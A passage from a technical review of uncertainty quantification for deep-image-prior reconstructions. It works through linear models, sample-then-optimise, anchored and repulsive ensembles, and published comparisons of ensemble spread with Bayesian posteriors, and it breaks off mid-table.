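A linear model with one component shows which errors the spread includes. Let x be the true strength of one pattern in the image, with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance 1. The measurement is y = x + n, and the noise n has variance 0.1. Each member of the ensemble starts at its own x₀, which has the same distribution as x, and gradient descent with a fixed kernel moves it towards the measurement:

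x_t = y + exp(−kt) (x₀ − y)

Here t is the fitting time and k is the speed at which the network fits this pattern. Let a = exp(−kt) be the fraction of the starting value that remains. In a large ensemble the random starts average out, so the mean is (1 − a)y, and the variance between members is a². The error of the mean is (1 − a)n − ax, which gives an expected squared error of

a² + 0.1 (1 − a)²

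The first term equals the ensemble variance. The second comes from the noise the network has copied. Every member copies the same noise, so this term adds nothing to the ensemble variance.

| kt | Ensemble variance | Expected squared error of the ensemble mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.175 |
| 1.2 | 0.091 | 0.140 |
| 2.4 | 0.0082 | 0.091 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 0.093 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 0.099 |

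The correct posterior variance is 0.1/1.1, or 0.091. At kt = 3 the ensemble mean is almost as accurate as the best possible estimate, but its typical error is six times the standard deviation between members. A nominal 90% interval based on that standard deviation would contain the true value about 21% of the time.

Choosing a better stopping time does not solve this. The error is lowest at kt = 2.4, where the ensemble mean equals the posterior mean, but the ensemble variance is 11 times too small. At kt = 1.2 the ensemble variance matches the posterior variance, but the mean is less accurate than at kt = 2.4. Since k differs between patterns, no single stopping time matches the variances for all of them.

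With longer fitting, the members increasingly reproduce the same noise, so closer agreement is weak evidence of a reliable result. *Uncertainty Quantification in Seismic Inversion Through Integrated Importance Sampling and Ensemble Methods* (2024) compares ensembles of 20 after 200 and 300 training epochs and treats the tighter clustering as a gain in reliability. In the linear model, the clustering tightens at every step, even when the reconstruction gets worse.

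The spread is a much better estimate of uncertainty for a component that the measurement does not contain. There k = 0, so every member keeps its starting value and the ensemble variance stays at 1, which is the correct posterior variance.

### Missing pixels and a shared architecture

A missing pixel in a DIP is not quite like the k = 0 component, because the network's kernel carries corrections into it from its neighbours. In the two-pixel example, pixel 1 has a noise-free measurement and pixel 2 is missing. Let c be the coupling between them, and suppose that the starting values have variance 1 and correlation ρ. At the end of the fit, the variance of pixel 2 between members is

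1 + c² − 2cρ = (1 − ρ²) + (c − ρ)²

The term 1 − ρ² is the posterior variance under the prior that the random starts define. If c and ρ are both 0.9, the ensemble variance is 0.19, which equals this posterior variance. If the coupling c is only 0.25 and ρ is still 0.9, the ensemble variance rises to 0.61. The ensemble mean is then a poor estimate, but the spread still matches its expected squared error, which is also 0.61.

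This match requires the true image to come from the same distribution as the random starts. Suppose c = ρ = 0.9 in the network, but an edge runs between the two pixels and makes their true values unrelated. The expected squared error is then 1 + 0.9² = 1.81, while the ensemble variance is still 0.19. All the members are biased towards similar values for neighbouring pixels, so their predictions cluster around a wrong value.

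The scale of the random starts also affects the ensemble's variance. If an image component that the measurement doesn't capture has a variance of 0.01 across the starts but a variance of 1 across real images, the ensemble's variance for that component is 100 times too small. Adding members makes the estimate of the spread more precise but doesn't correct either fault.

### Perturbing the measurement

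To supply the missing noise term, the user adds fresh noise ε, with the same variance as the real noise, to the measurement y for each member and fits the member to y + ε. In the one-component model, this adds 0.1(1 − a)² to the ensemble variance, which then equals the expected squared error of the mean at every stopping time. At kt = 3, both are 0.093.

The same holds for any fixed kernel and linear forward operator. A fit with a fixed number of steps then has the form x₀ + W(y − A x₀), where the matrix W depends on the kernel, the operator and the number of steps. The error of the ensemble mean is

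W n − (I − W A) x

and the deviation of a member from that mean is

W ε + (I − W A) x₀

The two expressions have the same covariance if the fresh noise ε has the same distribution as the real noise n, and the random start x₀ has the same distribution as the unknown image x.

Matching the error is not the same as giving the posterior, because an ensemble that stops at a bad time can state its large error correctly. To get the posterior, the user replaces the stopping time with a penalty that pulls each member towards its own random start. If the prior covariance of the image is C, each member minimises

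‖A x − (y + ε)‖² / s² + (x − x₀)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − x₀)

Researchers call this method sample-then-optimise. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* credits the loss to Papandreou and Yuille (2010). A short proof shows that the method gives exact posterior samples in the linear Gaussian case.

1. Setting the derivative to zero gives H x = Aᵀ(y + ε)/s² + C⁻¹x₀, where H = AᵀA/s² + C⁻¹.
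2. Both ε and x₀ average to zero, so the mean of x is H⁻¹Aᵀy/s², the posterior mean.
3. On the right-hand side, ε contributes a covariance of AᵀA/s² and x₀ contributes C⁻¹. These add up to H.
4. The covariance of x is therefore H⁻¹ H H⁻¹ = H⁻¹, the posterior covariance.

*Subspace Splitting Fast Sampling from Gaussian Posterior Distributions of Linear Inverse Problems* (2025) points out that the posterior covariance splits into a part from the prior and a part from the likelihood. In the one-component model, the random start contributes a variance of 0.008 (the prior part) and the perturbed data contribute 0.083 (the likelihood part). The plain ensemble at its best stopping time has a variance of 0.008, so it includes the prior part but lacks the likelihood part, which is 91% of the total.

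Antorán Cabiscol gives an equivalent formula that needs no iterative fit:

x = x₀ + C Aᵀ (A C Aᵀ + s² I)⁻¹ (y + ε − A x₀)

One draws a random image from the prior, simulates its measurement, and corrects the image based on the difference between that measurement and the perturbed data. Where the data give no information about a pixel, either directly or through correlated pixels, that pixel keeps its value from the random image.

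Individual members look worse after this change because each contains extra noise. The expected squared error of a single posterior sample is twice the posterior variance, which is 3 dB worse than the posterior mean. The average of five members has an expected squared error of 0.109 in the example, compared with 0.091 for a very large ensemble. It is therefore better to show the average as the reconstruction and use the members only to measure the spread.

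### Versions for neural networks

A network does not have the quadratic loss of the linear model, but the same idea carries over to its weights. Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks: Approximately Bayesian Ensembling*, draw an anchor θₘ for each member from the prior over the weights and penalise the distance from it. For a DIP, the loss of an anchored ensemble would be

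‖A f(zₘ; θ) − y‖² / s² + ‖θ − θₘ‖² / v

where v is the prior variance of each weight. This basic version leaves the data unperturbed. In the one-component model, its ensemble variance is 0.008, the same as for a plain ensemble at its best stopping time, so anchoring alone would not repair the error bars in denoising. Replacing y with y + ε adds the missing part.

Each ensemble member uses a new latent input zₘ, which defines a slightly different prior. An exact Bayesian calculation would give more weight to the inputs that explain the measurement better, whereas an ensemble weights them equally. The difference should shrink in very wide networks, where the prior hardly depends on the particular draw of z.

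*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) replaces the anchor with a second network whose weights are random and frozen. Each member's prediction is the sum of the frozen and trainable networks' outputs. In a DIP, the trainable network would have to cancel the frozen network's random image wherever that image doesn't fit the data, and what remains of the image would supply the spread in the missing regions. For a linear model with perturbed data and the right penalty, this again gives exact posterior samples.

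Neither method fully solves the problem that Lee and colleagues identified. Fitted wide networks are generally not samples from any posterior, because the covariance C of their random outputs at initialization differs from the tangent kernel K. In *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) correct this by adding a fixed random function to each member, which raises the starting covariance from C to K. In the limit of infinite width, the fitted members are then samples from a Gaussian process posterior with prior covariance K. They prove that the corrected ensemble is at least as uncertain as the plain one in that limit.

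The correction makes the ensemble Bayesian, but under a prior that may suit images poorly. Suppose K is 4 for a pixel with itself and 1 for two different pixels, about the ratio Tachella and colleagues calculated for a plain convolutional network on white noise. The coupling is then 0.25. If the starting values have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the plain ensemble gives the missing pixel a variance of 0.61, and the corrected one gives it 4 − 1²/4 = 3.75. If real images resembled the uncorrected random starts, 0.61 would be correct and the corrected ensemble's error bars would be 2.5 times too wide.

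The theory also assumes that the kernel stays fixed during the fit, whereas fitting a DIP with Adam changes it. The linearised DIP avoids this problem because its tangent model is linear in the weights. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models* gets its faster walnut error bars by applying the sample-then-optimise loss to the tangent model rather than to refitted networks. There appears to be no published test of anchors, frozen random functions or the kernel correction on refitted DIPs.

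### How much of the error do the members share?

Many DIP studies average several fits for accuracy, without using the spread as an error bar. Their results still say something about the spread. Let V be the variance between fits, and B the squared error that would remain after averaging infinitely many of them. A single fit has an expected squared error of B + V, and an average of M fits has B + V/M. If averaging raises the PSNR by g decibels, the share of a single fit's squared error that varies between fits is

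V / (B + V) = (1 − 10^(−g/10)) · M / (M − 1)

Ulyanov and colleagues gained 0.57 dB by averaging two denoising runs. *Accelerated MRI with Un-trained Neural Networks* (2020) reconstructs knee scans from a quarter of the usual data by fitting a convolutional decoder to each scan. Averaging 20 fits raised the mean PSNR over 18 images from 32.13 to 32.72 dB.

The third case is Bagged-DIP, which Chen, Hou and colleagues (2024) developed in *Bagged Deep Image Prior for Recovering Images in the Presence of Speckle Noise*. Speckle multiplies each pixel by a random factor and occurs in radar and ultrasound images. Their algorithm alternates between a step that improves the likelihood and a DIP fit to the result. A complex network copies noise in that fit, while a simple one can't reproduce fine detail. They therefore keep the complex network and reduce its variance by averaging three estimates of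 each 128 by 128 pixel image. The first estimate comes from one network fitted to the whole image, the second from four networks fitted to 64 by 64 patches, and the third from 16 networks fitted to 32 by 32 patches.

In the reported test, with 50 measurements of the same scene, the average was 0.5 to 1 dB better than the three estimates. On average across images and sampling rates, the whole method beat an earlier DIP algorithm by 1.1 to 1.5 dB, though averaging is not the only difference between the two algorithms.

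| Study | Fits averaged | Gain in PSNR | Squared error that varies between fits | Typical error of the average, divided by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulyanov and colleagues, denoising | 2 | 0.57 dB | 25% | 1.9 |
| *Accelerated MRI with Un-trained Neural Networks* | 20 | 0.59 dB | 13% | 2.6 |
| Chen and colleagues, speckle | 3 | 0.5 to 1 dB | 16% to 31% | 1.6 to 2.3 |

The last two columns are calculated from the formula, treating the average PSNR as if it came from one image and the fits as equally accurate. They suggest that most of the error is common to all the fits, and that error bars based on the spread would be too narrow by roughly a factor of two. The factor was six in the linear model at kt = 3. One likely reason for the difference is that a real image also contains patterns the network fits slowly, where the random start still matters.

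These figures are rough. The MRI paper also reports a gain of more than 0.5 dB from averaging two decoders, which by the same formula would imply a gain of at least 1 dB from 20, not the 0.59 dB in its table. Its reference images can contain measurement errors, which would count here as shared error. For denoising, *DeepRED* (2019) reports 30.53 dB for a DIP with both types of averaging, compared with 31.00 dB in the original paper, a difference almost as large as the gain from the second run.

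For Bagged-DIP, the same calculation implies a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.85 between the errors of the three estimates. Chen and colleagues call the estimates weakly dependent, but they mean only that the correlation is not close to 1 or −1. All three estimates of a pixel use the same noisy data at that pixel. Unlike a change of random seed, the different patch sizes vary one aspect of the architecture, so part of the disagreement reflects systematic differences between the estimates. Chen and colleagues average the three estimates and don't present their spread as an uncertainty map.

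Two fits can have the same PSNR and still produce different images, because their errors can be equally large but in different places, as the gain from averaging shows. Cheng and colleagues ran each method ten times, and the denoising PSNR of a DIP with averaging varied by only 0.03 dB, or 0.7% in squared error, but this does not show that the ten images agreed.

### Direct comparisons of spread with error

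No study in tomography, microscopy, astronomy or seismology appears to have refitted a DIP from many seeds and reported how closely the spread of the reconstructions matches their error. In 2022, Antorán and colleagues called reliable uncertainty for DIP reconstructions "a relatively unexplored topic". Their CT comparison included dropout but no ensemble of refits.

The closest example is *Dynamic MRI Reconstruction Via Dual Deep Priors and Low-Rank Plus Sparse Modeling* (2026), which reconstructs a series of heart images with two untrained networks, one for the slowly varying background and one for movement. The paper shows the mean and standard deviation over four random seeds for one example. It takes the low standard deviation as a sign of consistent reconstructions, but adds that structured artefacts may remain. Runs that share a measurement and architecture can be expected to produce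 such errors, which remain in the mean while the spread is low. The comparison is only visual, and four seeds determine a standard deviation only to within about 40%.

Computing time is one reason for the lack of tests. In *Accelerated MRI with Un-trained Neural Networks*, fitting a single slice took 63.5 minutes, so 20 fits would take 21 hours on the same graphics processor. Starting from weights fitted to another knee makes each fit ten times faster, but using that start for every member would remove the ensemble's main source of disagreement.

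*Phase retrieval via Zernike phase contrast microscopy with an untrained neural network* (2025) notes that its results "may fluctuate slightly over each trial" because the starting weights and other parts of the method are random. Results that differ only slightly between trials can still share a large error.

Radio astronomers have used other methods. *SIFARI* (2026) fits a network that maps sky coordinates to brightness, then samples weights around that one fit to map the uncertainty. Aghabiglou, Chu and colleagues (2024) do use different random starts in *R2D2 image reconstruction with model uncertainty quantification in radio astronomy* and find very low model uncertainty, but their networks learn from a training set.

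Seismologists use full waveform inversion to estimate the speed of sound underground from recorded waves. *Implicit Full Waveform Inversion with Deep Neural Representation* (2022) fits an untrained coordinate network to the recordings and rejects repeated fits as too slow. It instead runs one fitted network 1,000 times with dropout, and finds that the standard deviation has a similar pattern to the error but does not equal it. *Deep Bayesian inference for seismic imaging with tasks* (2021) samples the weights of an untrained convolutional network with Langevin dynamics.

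Yang, Saad and colleagues (2024) use a method closer to an ensemble in *Conditional Image Prior for Uncertainty Quantification in Full Waveform Inversion*. They make 50 versions of an existing estimate of underground wave speeds by adding smooth random perturbations of up to 300 metres per second. They train one network to produce all 50 versions, each from its own label, then fit every version to the same recordings for 100 iterations. The versions converge close to their mean, and the remaining spread is largest at depth and along the edges, where the waves provide little information.

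That pattern is sensible, and the linear model predicts it. The model also predicts that the spread will leave out the noise in the recordings, because all 50 versions share it. The versions also share one set of weights and one initial estimate, so an error in that estimate can persist in all of them. Yang and colleagues take the near-identical maps at iterations 90 and 100 as a sign of convergence. But if k were 0.001 per iteration for some poorly measured component, its variance would fall by only 2% over those ten iterations, even though that variance would eventually disappear.

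## Are ensembles a form of Bayesian inference, and which is better calibrated?

In a linear model, an ensemble gives exact posterior samples if each member is fitted to its own randomly perturbed copy of the data and regularised towards its own random draw from the prior. Plain ensembles of neural networks do neither, and researchers disagree about whether they still count as Bayesian. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed theirs as an alternative to Bayesian networks. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) argues that this contrast is mistaken and that ensembles are a form of approximate Bayesian averaging. The distinction matters in practice because, if the members approximate the posterior, their spread estimates the posterior standard deviation, and adding members should make that estimate more accurate.

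### Covering several solutions

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, start from the predictive distribution, which averages a network's outputs over the posterior of its weights. Nearly every method approximates this average using a finite number of weight settings. Wilson and Izmailov argue that these settings needn't be posterior samples, as long as the approximation is close. A second setting that produces the same output as the first does little to improve the approximation.

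The argument assumes that a network's predictions vary little around one solution and a lot between solutions. Mean-field variational inference draws all its samples from around one solution, so most are redundant, whereas five refits may find five solutions. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) found evidence for this assumption. Networks trained from different random starts made different predictions, but networks sampled around a single training run, using dropout, weight averaging or local Gaussians, made similar predictions even when their weights were far apart.

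Wilson and Izmailov tested the idea on a one-dimensional regression problem. For a nearly exact reference, they combined 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which samples the posterior by simulating a particle moving over it and correcting for simulation errors. An ensemble of 50 networks gave uncertainty similar to the reference in the gaps between clusters of data, where mean-field inference was extremely overconfident. Adding networks brought the ensemble closer to the reference, but adding samples barely improved mean-field inference.

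A good approximation also has to weight each solution correctly, which a plain ensemble doesn't do. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) describes the ensemble as replacing the posterior with equally weighted spikes at local MAP estimates. The spikes have no width, and the number at each solution depends on how often gradient descent ends there. Suppose one solution sets a missing pixel to 0.9 and has 90% of the posterior probability, while another sets it to 0.1 and has 10%. The posterior mean is 0.82 and the standard deviation is 0.24. If random starts reach each solution half the time, the ensemble's mean approaches 0.50 and its standard deviation approaches 0.40 as members are added.

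Wilson and Izmailov propose MultiSWAG to account for the width around each solution, which a plain ensemble leaves out. It fits a Gaussian to the network weights around each ensemble member and draws 20 networks from each Gaussian. On badly corrupted images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, MultiSWAG had a clearly better log-likelihood than a plain ensemble, with no extra training time. But because it draws the same number of networks from every Gaussian, it still counts all solutions equally.

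### Members that repel one another

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, object that nothing in a plain ensemble keeps its members different from one another. They can differ only because of their random starts, the random choice of training examples at each step, or the number of solutions that gradient descent can reach. A DIP has no random choice of examples. D'Angelo and Fortuin also cite a finding that an ensemble's test error approaches that of a single network as the networks grow, and conclude that larger networks are harder to keep diverse.

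They add a force that pushes the members apart. Member i moves by

wᵢ(new) = wᵢ + ε [ ∇ log p(wᵢ | y) − Σⱼ ∇k(wᵢ, wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ) ]

where ε is the step size and k is a kernel, a function that is large when two sets of weights are close together. The first term in the brackets pulls the member towards a peak of the posterior, as in an ordinary ensemble. The fraction estimates the slope of the log-density of the members, and subtracting it pushes each one out of crowded regions. The forces balance when the density of the members matches the posterior.

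Suppose the ensemble members for the earlier one-pixel posterior, which has mean 0.66 and variance V = 0.008, are Gaussian around that mean with variance v. The posterior pulls a member at distance d from the mean back with strength d/V, and the other members push it away with strength d/v, so the ensemble settles at v = V. Without the push, every member would end at 0.66. The kernel blurs the estimated density, which makes this result inexact. With a Gaussian kernel of variance b², the push is d/(v + b²) and the ensemble settles at v = V − b². If b² is 0.002, the variance is a quarter too small. D'Angelo and Fortuin's convergence argument therefore needs infinitely many members, so that the density estimate becomes exact.

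Very different weights can produce the same function, so pushing the networks' weights apart may not make their outputs differ. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also developed a version that pushes the outputs apart. They trained both versions and a plain ensemble on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and on CIFAR-10. The next table gives the results for their simplest density estimate. Calibration error is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. Detection measures how well the uncertainty separates test images from images of a different kind, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 being chance.

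| Test | Plain ensemble | Repulsion between weights | Repulsion between outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, accuracy | 91.12% | 91.24% | 91.26% |
| Clothing, calibration error | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Clothing, detection | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.971 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 85.55% | 85.90% | 84.89% |
| CIFAR-10, calibration error | 0.049 | 0.053 | 0.044 |
| CIFAR-10, detection | 0.843 | 0.838 | 0.791 |

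The paper's results don't support its claim that all its methods improve on plain ensembles in accuracy and diversity. Repulsion between outputs lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, and repulsion between weights slightly lowered the measured diversity on both datasets. Calibration improved in only one of the four comparisons in the table, so aiming at the true posterior did not reliably improve it in these tests.

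The paper's one-dimensional regression test also conflicts with Wilson and Izmailov's. In the paper's test, the plain ensemble failed to show the uncertainty between two clusters of data, while an ensemble with repulsion between its members' outputs came very close to HMC. Both tests used small networks on synthetic data. How far an ensemble's predictions spread between clusters depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the training, so neither result shows how plain ensembles behave in general.

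### The missing entropy term

Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, derive both kinds of method from one problem. They look for a distribution Q over the weights that minimises

∫ ℓ(θ) dQ(θ) + λ D(Q, P)

Here ℓ is the loss, P is a reference distribution such as the prior, D measures how far Q is from P, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. If ℓ is the negative log-likelihood, D is the KL divergence and λ is 1, the solution is the Bayesian posterior. Ordinary variational inference searches for Q within a simple family, such as Gaussians. The alternative is to represent Q by a set of networks and move them all downhill. With the KL divergence, each network then moves in the direction

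−∇ℓ(θ) + λ ∇ log p(θ) − λ ∇ log q(θ)

where p is the prior density and q is the current density of the networks. The last term comes from the entropy of Q and spreads the networks out. Langevin sampling produces the same effect with random noise, and repulsive ensembles estimate the term with a kernel. A plain ensemble leaves it out, following the first term alone or, with weight decay, the first two. The same omission makes a generator with random inputs collapse to a single image.

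Without the penalty, the problem has no unique answer. If two sets of weights have the same lowest loss, a 50:50 mixture of them is as good as a 99:1 mixture, so the random starts determine what share of the members each solution gets. A strictly convex penalty removes this ambiguity. Wild and colleagues use one to build a new repulsive ensemble, and prove that it converges to the unique optimum as the number of members and the training time go to infinity. That optimum differs from the usual posterior, which they regard as one option among many because the assumptions that justify Bayes' rule often fail in modern machine learning.

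A plain ensemble is therefore Bayesian in only a limited sense. It uses the likelihood and sometimes the prior, but its spread matches the posterior's only if the random starts happen to produce the right amount of variation, and they never produce the variation due to measurement noise.

### Tests on trained classifiers

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the best-known comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained classifiers on images, text and online advertising data, then tested them on data increasingly different from the training data. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, to the test images at five levels of severity. They compared ensembles of ten networks with Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference, Bayesian treatments of the last layer, and temperature scaling, which uses held-out data to rescale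 a trained network's confidence.

The methods had similar calibration errors on mildly corrupted images, but on badly corrupted ones the ensembles had the highest accuracy and the lowest calibration error. Going up to 50 members still helped, but five gave most of the benefit. Temperature scaling worked well on uncorrupted images but got worse as corruption increased, so good calibration on familiar data didn't guarantee it elsewhere. On heavily rotated or shifted handwritten digits, mean-field inference did better than the ensembles and the other methods by a wide margin, although it was the least accurate method on normal digits.

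Ovadia and colleagues compared ensembles with Bayesian approximations that are practical to compute, but these need not behave like the exact posterior. Wilson and Izmailov make this objection, pointing out that the Bayesian methods in the benchmark each concentrate on a single solution. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) addressed it in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* by running HMC on modern networks with the full training set, which took far more computation than is practical in normal use. HMC predicted better than ensembles on ordinary test data, but generalised surprisingly poorly to corrupted data. The ensembles' predictions were about as close to HMC's as SGLD's were, and closer than those of mean-field inference.

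These results support Wilson and Izmailov's claim that ensembles approximate the posterior better than mean-field inference. They also undermine the assumption that a better approximation gives better uncertainty estimates, because the most faithful sampler had trouble with the corrupted data on which ensembles had done well. The quality of a posterior depends on its prior and likelihood, and a DIP's prior over the weights has little justification, so even an exact sampler could produce poor error bars.

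### Would one larger network do as well?

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as a single network, so its advantage might come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by doubling the number of filters in single networks. This improved neither accuracy nor calibration under medium to severe corruption. But doubling the filters multiplies the weights in most layers by about four, so these networks were still much smaller than the ensemble.

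Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* They found that a larger single network can match an ensemble's accuracy, uncertainty estimates and robustness. Disagreement between the ensemble's members added little to the quality of the uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data, and mostly tracked how much a larger single network would have improved the same predictions.

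*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies random feature models, which are networks with random, frozen inner layers and a fitted last layer. When such models have more weights than data points, an infinite ensemble makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The variance between the members' predictions then measures the expected effect of making the model larger, which isn't uncertainty in the usual sense.

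The two-pixel example shows the effect. Let the two pixels have correlation 0.9, let pixel 1 have a noise-free value of 0.8, and let the network have p Gaussian random features, with the last layer starting at zero. Averaged over random features, the prediction for the missing pixel is 0.72, exactly what an infinitely wide network would give. The variance between members is

0.8² × (1 − 0.9²) / (p − 2)

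| Number of features | Standard deviation between members | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.123 | 0.436 |
| 100 | 0.035 | 0.436 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.436 |

The disagreement between members vanishes as the network grows, although the missing pixel remains just as uncertain. If the last layer starts at random values drawn from the prior, each member also keeps part of its own starting image, and the standard deviation between members approaches 0.436. A DIP starts from random values, so its spread need not vanish. But in a wide network the useful part of the spread comes entirely from the starting images.

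Recent work hasn't resolved the disagreement. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, concludes that diversity between members predicts the quality of the uncertainty estimates. It rates plain ensembles as highly diverse, and dropout and SWAG (the single-solution version of MultiSWAG) as limited to one solution. Abe and colleagues' results suggest that this diversity matters less than it appears to. The review also notes that some of the ratings that place newer methods above plain ensembles come from the papers that proposed those methods, and have had little independent testing.

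### Ensembles against a Bayesian method in MRI

*Trustworthy MRI Reconstruction via Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification with Sparsity Prior Models* (Eldaly, Figini and Alexander, 2026) found a clear advantage for Bayesian inference in imaging. The method has no neural network. It combines a Gaussian likelihood with a prior that favours either low total variation or few large wavelet coefficients (a wavelet describes detail at a particular place and scale). It draws 20,000 samples of the image by Markov chain Monte Carlo, discards the first 17,000, and uses the standard deviation of the rest as the uncertainty map.

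They compared this with ensembles of MoDL and VarNet, two networks trained to reconstruct MRI scans. The test used brain images of 256 by 256 pixels and simulated scans that kept 5% to 40% of the data. The table gives the average correlation between each method's uncertainty map and its error map.

| Method | 5% of the data | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, total variation | 0.748 | 0.730 | 0.702 |
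| Bayesian, wavelets | 0.735 | 0.717 | 0.700 |
| MoDL ensemble | 0.397 | 0.327 | 0.202 |
| VarNet ensemble | 0.336 | 0.278 | 0.236 |

The gap is large and consistent, but the two approaches measure different things. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the images that could explain a measurement. Suppose that a pixel is 0.2 in half of those images and 0.8 in the other half. Every well-trained ensemble member then returns 0.5, so the members agree even though each is wrong by 0.3. Disagreement between members reflects uncertainty in the weights after training, while the spread of the Bayesian samples reflects the range of images that fit the scan. Eldaly and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

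A predicted variance doesn't always fill this gap. In *Uncertainty Quantification in HSI Reconstruction using Physics-Aware Diffusion Priors and Optics-Encoded Measurements*, Romero, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a network with a variance output to recover colour spectra from ordinary colour photographs. Two spectra can produce the same colour in a photograph. In their example, the network's error band mostly covered one such spectrum but missed the other, a result they call "confidently wrong".

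Correlation is also hard to compare between methods, because even a perfect map doesn't reach 1. Suppose that the errors are Gaussian and every stated standard deviation is exactly right. If c is the variation of the stated standard deviations across the image, divided by their mean, the correlation between the map and the size of the errors is

0.798 c / √(0.363 + c²)

This correlation is 0.31 for c = 0.25, 0.68 for c = 1, and never more than 0.80. If the true uncertainty were fairly uniform, even a perfect map of it would therefore score no better than the MoDL ensemble did. Total variation tends to leave small errors in flat regions and large ones at edges, which raises c and makes a high correlation easier to reach. The published results can't be used to correct for this, because they include neither the networks' reconstruction errors nor the average size of any method's error bars.

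Other choices also favour the Bayesian method. Eldaly and colleagues chose two of its sampler settings to minimise error against the true images. They don't report how many networks each ensemble contained or how many training images they used. They also didn't test interval coverage, so the results can't be used to judge calibration in the strict sense. They describe the sampling pattern in this comparison as unused in practice.

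The study shows that the spread of a trained ensemble can be a poor guide to where a reconstruction is wrong. It tested no Bayesian networks, so it isn't evidence that they do better. For a DIP user, its most useful result may be that an explicit prior gives an informative map without training images, in 7 to 9.5 minutes per image on a laptop.

### An ensemble of posterior samplers

A trained ensemble and a posterior sampler measure different kinds of uncertainty, so a user can combine them. *Conformalized Generative Bayesian Imaging* (2025) trains five copies of a generative model that draws possible images for a given measurement. The average variance within a copy is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, here the ambiguity of the measurement. The variance between the copies' mean images is the epistemic part. For CT, each copy was trained on 11,220 images and produced 128 samples per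 scan. For MRI, the training set had 70,172 images.

As expected, the epistemic part of the uncertainty shrank as the CT training set grew from an eighth of its full size to all of it, and rose around simulated metal implants that the training images didn't contain. In both CT and MRI, the ensemble had a better predictive log-likelihood than any of its five members.

Part of that improvement is automatic, because a mixture always scores at least as well as the average of its members. If one member gives the true value a probability density of 1 and another gives it 4, their average log-density is 0.69, while their equal mixture has a density of 2.5 and a log-density of 0.92. A mixture isn't guaranteed to beat its best member, so that result is evidence for the ensemble. But the ensemble also had five times the training and five times the samples, and the comparison included no single model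 with the same budget.

In another test, models filled in handwritten digits from 10% of their pixels. An ensemble of five separately trained models gave better images and a better predictive log-likelihood than dropout or SWAG. Adding dropout after the convolutional layers severely damaged the results, while using only the network's existing dropout layers worked much better. The ensemble's advantage agrees with the classifier benchmarks, but the test covered just 25 digits, and dropout and SWAG are again approximations around one solution.

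### What carries over to a single image

None of these experiments refits a DIP. The tests with corrupted photographs are less relevant to it, because they measure how a trained network handles unfamiliar inputs, and a DIP makes no predictions for new inputs. The one-dimensional regression tests are more relevant, because filling a hole in an image is also a regression problem, from pixel positions to brightness, with a gap in the data. The two published tests give conflicting results on whether a plain ensemble's predictions spread out enough across such a gap.

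The epistemic uncertainty of a trained ensemble also has no exact counterpart in a DIP ensemble, because a DIP has no training set to enlarge. The members of a DIP ensemble disagree mainly about the parts of the image that the measurement does not determine. In this respect a DIP ensemble is closer to a posterior sampler than an ensemble of MoDL networks is, and the poor MRI correlations don't show that a DIP ensemble would fail.

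Repulsion between outputs would push the reconstructed images apart, as a DIP user would want. But five images differ from their average in at most four independent directions, while a 256 by 256 image can vary in 65,536, so a density estimate from five members would be extremely crude. No published work appears to test repulsion between refitted DIPs.

The costs differ most of all. If training one network takes time T, the user restores n images, and one pass through a network takes time t, a trained ensemble of M networks costs

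M T / n + M t

per image. Suppose that five networks take two days each to train and then restore 10,000 scans. The training adds about 1.4 minutes per scan, and the extra passes add very little. A DIP ensemble costs M full fits for every image, however many images there are. For the knee scans fitted with untrained networks, five fits of one slice would take more than five hours. The fits are independent, so five processors can finish them in the time of one, but the total computation stays the same.

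This makes other uses of the same computation more attractive than they are for trained networks. In the denoising tests by Tölle and colleagues, mean-field inference and SGLD each needed roughly half as much computation as five refits would. But one run of either method tends to stay near one solution, so refitting is better when the user suspects several quite different images. There is a stronger case for the linearised DIP when the user wants a standard deviation around one good reconstruction, since it beat dropout for single pixels in CT. Antorán Cabiscol notes that the computation needed for the exact method grows with the cube of the number of weights or measurements. He also found that early stopping and normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside many networks, interfere with the usual way of choosing the method's prior, and he developed corrections for both.

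The next table compares the methods as published studies have used them. Times are relative to one plain DIP fit unless a unit is given. The last column lists the choices researchers made using true images, which a user with a single measurement doesn't have.

| Method | Cost per image | Solutions covered | Does the spread include measurement noise? | Effect on the reconstruction | Chosen with true images |
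|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | 2.76 | Usually one | Yes in theory, if the injected noise has the right scale | Averaging helps, but long runs can copy the noise | Step-size decay, weight decay |
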